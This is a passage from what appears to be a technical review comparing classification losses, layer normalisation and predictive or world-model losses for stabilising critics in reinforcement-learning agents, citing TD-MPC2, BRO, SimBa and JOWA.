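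Classification adds almost no computation. A final layer with 512 input features needs 512 weights for a single output and 51,712 for 101 bins, which is about 1% of a critic with 5 million parameters. A predictive loss usually requires more computation and careful weighting. BRO ran about 25% faster than TD-MPC2, but some of TD-MPC2's running time comes from planning, so the difference overstates the time that prediction adds.

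HL-Gauss has worked on the widest range of problems, from Atari to robot arms and word games. Most tests of normalised critics used simulated robots that gave the agent exact joint positions. Layer normalisation alone did not stabilise the large transformer critics of Dong and colleagues. Predictive losses may still have an advantage when rewards are rare, because classification and normalisation add no new training signal.

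### Combining prediction with a stabilised critic

If normalisation and classification already make a critic stable, a predictive loss might add little. Lee and colleagues partly tested this by replacing TD-MPC2's encoder with a SimBa encoder with the same number of parameters. Average return over three seeds rose by 170 points on hard DeepMind Control tasks. Good architecture therefore helps an agent that already has a predictive loss, but the test does not show whether the loss is still useful once the architecture is good.

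JOWA provides some evidence that a world-model loss helps even when values are learned by classification. It scored lower without that loss, although part of the drop came from losing the ability to plan.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* tests a self-prediction loss in an agent that does not plan. The loss had mixed effects, and the agent also used layer normalisation and a classification loss. A predictive loss can therefore still help a critic that has both, but not reliably.

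The 2026 results are more favourable to prediction. In the NASDAQ experiments, predicting the next observation still helped after the researchers normalised the inputs, though it helped less than normalisation did. They tested this at one network size and did not vary the classification loss. None of these experiments compared normalised, classification-trained critics with and without a predictive loss at several sizes, so it is unclear whether prediction becomes more or less useful as such critics grow.
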